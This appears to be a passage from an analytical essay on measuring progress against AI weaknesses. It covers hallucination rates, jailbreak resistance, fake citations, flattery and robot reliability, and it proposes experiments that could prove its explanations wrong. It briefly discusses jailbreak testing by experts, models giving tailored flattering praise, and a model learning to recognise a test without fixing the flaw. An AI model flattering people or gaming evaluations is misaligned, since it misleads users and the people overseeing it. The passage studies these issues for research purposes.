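Progress on obscure facts was about as fast as on the ARC puzzles when measured by the conditional hallucination rate, but about six times slower when measured by the share of questions that the best model can't answer. The recall figure also depends on its starting point. It is 23 months starting from the 54% accuracy first reported for Gemini 3 Pro, but 13 months starting a few days earlier, from the 39% at launch. Both figures probably understate the speed of progress because the new version has harder questions.

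A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. Its conditional rate is 30/40, or 75%. If it then declines a random half of the questions it used to answer, it gets 30 right and 15 wrong, and declines 55. The rate drops to 15/70, or 21%, although the model is no better at telling what it knows. The net score is the safer measure because it falls from 30 to 15. The comparison also has different models at its two ends, and the one with the 4% rate answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

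For jailbreaks, both measures are correct. The count of broken systems shows no progress until an expert gives up on breaking one. The time needed to find a jailbreak does show progress, but it could keep doubling for years while every system can still be broken. The time is more useful for judging the risk from a casual attacker, and the count is more useful for judging the risk from a well-funded group.

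Another choice is whether to measure models or their effects. Queen and Zou count invented citations as expired, but fake references in published papers have become more common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. A Columbia University study of science and engineering papers, reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*, found fake references in one in 435 papers in early 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023. A separate study of PubMed, a database of medical research, found that the rate rose about tenfold.

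Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia, told Nature that the likely cause is wider use of language models, including older ones. If models invent a tenth as many references per paper but 40 times as many authors use the models, the number of invented references quadruples. So a weakness can disappear from the newest models while its effects keep growing.

### Predictions that could fail

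If jailbreaks still work because attackers keep changing their methods, old attacks should stop working while new ones succeed about as often as before. AISI could test this each year by replaying the previous year's jailbreaks on the newest models and giving a new team of experts a fixed 40 hours to break each model. If both success rates fall together, the explanation is wrong. There is already evidence against its strongest form from image classifiers, where attack programs from 2020 still beat the best 2024 defence on about a quarter of images.

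A developer could test the missing-data explanation with a randomised trial. It would collect 2,000 obscure facts that its current model gets wrong, pick half at random, and add dozens of rewritten documents about that half to the next training run. If the explanation is right, accuracy should rise mainly on the facts with extra documents. If accuracy rose equally on both halves, the gain would come from better recall rather than the added text. Testing Brooks's version of the argument would require training two robot policies on the same hours of the same tasks, one with touch readings and one without. If the policy without touch handled slippery and fragile objects just as well, a lack of touch data would not explain the slow progress in dexterity.

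Flattery could be used to test whether ease of checking matters. If it does, tailored praise should decline quickly once a company rewards its model for giving the same assessment both times in the paired essay assessments, which already make the flaw easy to check. A reasonable deadline is 16 months, the average lifetime of the flaws that expired. The company would have to measure the result on new kinds of work, such as business plans or songs, in case the model had only learned to recognise the test. If models still tailored their praise after that much training, easy checking would not have been enough.

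The rare-failure explanation implies that error rates halve at similar speeds in slow and fast domains, but that people demand more halvings in the slow ones. The laundry robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners needed help 8% of the time. Getting that down to 0.1% would take 6.3 halvings, or a little over three years if the rate halved every six months, as it does for computer chores. At the 20-month pace METR found for Tesla's driving software, it would take more than ten years. Robot companies could settle the question by publishing, every quarter for two years, how much help their machines need on one unchanged job. If the figure took much more than a year to halve, a strict standard could not be the main reason for slow progress.

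If guessing persists because developers reward it, a company that starts to penalise wrong answers should cut them sharply within a release or two. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both gave enough wrong answers in June 2026 for a sharp cut to be possible. To test this, the company would need to announce the size of the penalty before training, so that nobody could redefine "effort" afterwards, and then report right and wrong answers separately on new questions. The explanation fails if wrong answers stay near their old level. It also fails if right answers fall by the same proportion as wrong ones, because the model would then only be answering less often.
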